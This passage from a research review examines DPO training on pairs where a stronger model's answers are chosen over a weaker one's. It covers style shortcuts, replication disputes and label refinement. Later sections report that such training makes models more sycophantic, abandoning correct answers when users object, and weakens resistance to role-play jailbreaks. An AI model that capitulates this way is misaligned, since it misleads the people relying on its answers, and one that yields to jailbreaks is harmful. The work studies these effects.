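| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |
| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 (one pair only) | | |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +1.14 | −2.99 (one pair only) | | |

### Style as a shortcut

Curci and colleagues blame style cues that reveal which model wrote an answer. Suppose the larger model writes the chosen answers and uses a certain marker, such as a box around the final result, in 90% of them, while the smaller model writes the rejected answers and uses it in 30%. Only the chosen answer has the marker in 63% of pairs, and a guess is right half the time in the 34% where both or neither have it, so the marker alone is enough to identify the chosen answer in 80% of pairs. DPO rewards the model for using the marker, even if it doesn't make answers better.

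The cue can be stronger than its average over the dataset suggests. Suppose the larger model uses the marker in 90% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its programming answers, while the smaller model uses it in 30% and 90%. With equally many prompts of each kind, both models use the marker 60% of the time, so it looks harmless. But a model that can tell mathematics from programming can still identify the chosen answer from the marker 80% of the time.

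When a judge compares answers from many models, the same model's answer wins on some prompts and loses on others. The model's habits then no longer correlate with whether an answer is preferred or rejected, except for habits that better models generally share.

The training results matched what this account predicts. With single-pair data, the trained models were about 27 percentage points better at telling chosen from rejected answers, yet they improved less on benchmarks. Length was one obvious cue, since the chosen answer was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs. Length can't be the only cue, because the larger OLMo2 models wrote the longer answer less than half the time, and training OLMo2-1B-SFT on their pairs gave no better results.

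The evidence for style as the main cause is indirect, however. Curci and colleagues considered it impractical to remove every misleading feature from such a varied dataset, so they tested the idea by mixing more models. Their closest comparison mixed answers from seven of the same models. Over the four chat models where they tried this, the average gain rose from 0.4 points to 0.65, while judged data gave 2.5. A mixture of nine mostly different models reached 1.0. Variety on its own therefore closed only a small part of the gap. (In the mixture of seven, each model's answers were still always chosen or always rejected, so some of the shortcut remained.)

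The relabelling test by Geng and colleagues is also evidence against style as a sufficient explanation. After GPT-4o relabelled their pairs, authorship predicted the label in 80.5% of them instead of all. This weakened every style cue, but the model's average did not improve.

### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement disappears when the models are grouped by their earlier training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already a finished chat model when it gained 0.4 to 0.6 points from weak pairs. The average gain was also 0.4 points across the four chat models that Curci and colleagues trained on all five pairs. Both teams therefore found small effects from single-pair data on finished chat models.

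The real conflict is over models that had only been through SFT. Geng and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT, and the replication trained its 1B counterpart on prompts from a similar Ai2 dataset. On the four benchmarks the replication used for the 1B model, the 7B model gained 6.1 points from a single pair and 7.0 from judged data, while the 1B model lost 0.14 points from a single pair and gained 4.80 from judged data. The choice of benchmarks therefore doesn't explain the difference, even allowing for small differences in scoring.

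One possible explanation is the quality of the rejected answers relative to the trained model. Geng and colleagues used answers from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the rejected ones, and that model is weaker than OLMo-2-7B-SFT on GSM8K (66.2 against 73.5). In two of the replication's five model pairs, the rejected answers came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished version of the model being trained, OLMo2-1B-SFT. OLMo2-1B-Instruct scores 67.5 on GSM8K and OLMo2-1B-SFT scores 51.9, so DPO pushed the model away from answers better than its own. Gemma2-9B, the rejected model in a third pair, scores 79.5.

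Those three pairs lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's average by 0.4 to 0.9 points, while the two that rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B raised it by 0.5 and 0.7. This pattern is expected, but the differences are no larger than the noise. On the four chat models, the OLMo2 pairs mostly did as well as the Qwen3 pairs or better. Rejecting good answers may explain part of the failure, but the largest gain from the better pairs, 0.7 points, is still far below 5.

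The replication also included the pairing from *Olmo 3*, which uses Qwen3-32B's answers as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. This pairing added about 2 points to the Think models and 0.7 to OLMo2-1B-SFT. The trained models differ in size, and so do the answers they were trained on, because Curci and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. Pairs that contrast long chains of reasoning may improve a model more than pairs of short answers that differ mostly in format.

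Training settings could also matter. Results with single-pair data were so sensitive to the learning rate that Curci and colleagues extended their search to lower rates partway through, and some of their chat-model results still come from the original, higher range. They trained for 1,000 updates of 128 pairs, while Geng and colleagues used fewer pairs per update and several times as many updates. Curci and colleagues also chose their settings on separate questions, which is a stricter procedure. Picking the best of many runs could have added perhaps a point to the Tülu result, but is very unlikely to have added five.

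They also discarded answers that hit the length limit, which would remove most of the loops that small models sometimes get stuck in. Learning not to loop could explain some of the earlier gain, but probably only a small part, because the rejected answers in the best pairs were only slightly longer than the chosen ones (776 tokens against 709).

A direct test would train OLMo2-1B-SFT on the Qwen 2.5 pairs that worked for its 7B relative, and the 7B model on the five pairs that failed. This would take little compute. Until someone does it, the size of the trained model and the choice of pair remain the most plausible reasons for the difference.

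### Comparisons that can't be trusted

In the experiments so far, a larger model usually wrote the better answer. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when nobody can reliably tell which answer is better. In place of a human supervisor who makes mistakes, they used a small model to write the example answers for SFT of a larger model. The larger model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a classifier built from the same small model chose which one to prefer.

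SFT worked fairly well, since the larger model ended up better than the small one that had taught it. Several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing in any of four set-ups, and sometimes made the model worse. The set-ups covered school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. When Ye and colleagues replaced the classifier with an evaluator that knew the right answers, DPO did improve the model on the mathematics task. The poor results on that task therefore came from the comparisons, and DPO could work with better ones.

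Tuning $\beta$ did not solve the problem. A low $\beta$ worked best with correct comparisons because it let the model move far from its starting point. But when the comparisons were unreliable, a low $\beta$ let the model fit the classifier's mistakes, and only a narrow range of high values gave any gain. These values also kept the model from unlearning the errors it had learned in SFT.

Unlike the pairs in delta learning, these pairs contain two answers from the same model. Neither answer is better on average before the classifier compares them, so the whole signal depends on the classifier. The classifier also has the same origin as the SFT answers, so it may well miss the errors that the larger model learned from them. That would be the harmful case in Theorem 6.1, where errors in the labels align with the student's own.

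Ye and colleagues got better results from the same unreliable comparisons by using them to correct the SFT data. They trained one model on each half of the examples and had it answer the prompts in the other half. Where the classifier rated the new answer above the old one, they replaced the old one, changing at most 15% of the examples per round. They then ran SFT again from the original pretrained model. This method, *iterative label refinement*, beat DPO in all four set-ups, whereas replacing answers at random made the model worse. SFT on models' own answers therefore helped here only when the answers were filtered, though an unreliable filter was enough.

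People working under time pressure were better judges than the small model. In a study with 1,000 instructions, workers had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. DPO on their choices improved the model at first, but the gains then levelled off, and label refinement again did better.

### Side effects: agreement with the user

A pair of models can differ in ways that nobody intended to teach. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study initially answered correctly, then objected in one of eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake.

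Olmo 3 7B Instruct gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. To find the cause, Blank and colleagues trained new versions of the model on parts of the preference data.

| Training after SFT | Gives up a correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO on the full data | 32% |
| DPO on Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B only | 35% |
| DPO on the same pairs reversed | 0.6% |

The judged half of the data and SFT on the chosen answers each produced less than half of the full increase. Six other preference losses had effects at least as strong as DPO's.

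Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues argue that the trained model learns this ratio, because DPO on pairs labelled by which model wrote each response in effect rewards writing like the chosen model and unlike the rejected one. They tested this with 15 pairs of models from three families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

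Hardly any examples in the data look like giving in to the user. Only 4% have more than one turn, and in just 11 of those does the user correct a fact. Chosen answers agreed with the user's view about as often as rejected ones did (5.9% and 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the effect. The effect seems to come from small contributions across the whole dataset, and it took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level of the released DPO model.

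Because of the reversed run, this is the clearest evidence from a full pipeline that the direction of the labels changes what a model learns. It also supports part of Curci and colleagues' argument, since the model picked up a trait of the chosen model that was unrelated to quality. Tülu-3-8B-SFT showed the same effect. After DPO on its original judged data, it gave in slightly less often than before, but when Qwen3-32B's answers were chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's, the rate more than doubled.

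### Side effects: safety

Geng and colleagues evaluated their Tülu models on six safety benchmarks. Three test whether a model refuses unsafe requests, and three test whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering such requests. Higher scores mean safer behavior. The last column shows how much better the chosen model resists jailbreaks than the rejected one.

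| Training of Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Chosen minus rejected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 90.1 | |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | +6.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | −13.5 |
| Original *Tulu 3* pairs | 95.6 | 79.1 | |

The preference pairs that gave the best benchmark average also weakened jailbreak resistance the most. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct is easier to jailbreak than the smaller Qwen-2.5 model, so training on pairs that favored its answers made the trained model easier to jailbreak too. On one set of jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character without rules, the trained model's score fell from 87.7 to 62.3.

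The sign of the gap explains only some of the results in the table. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, yet training on that pair still lowered the score by 8 points. Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is the prompts shared by all of these datasets, which may give the two models few occasions to differ on safety.
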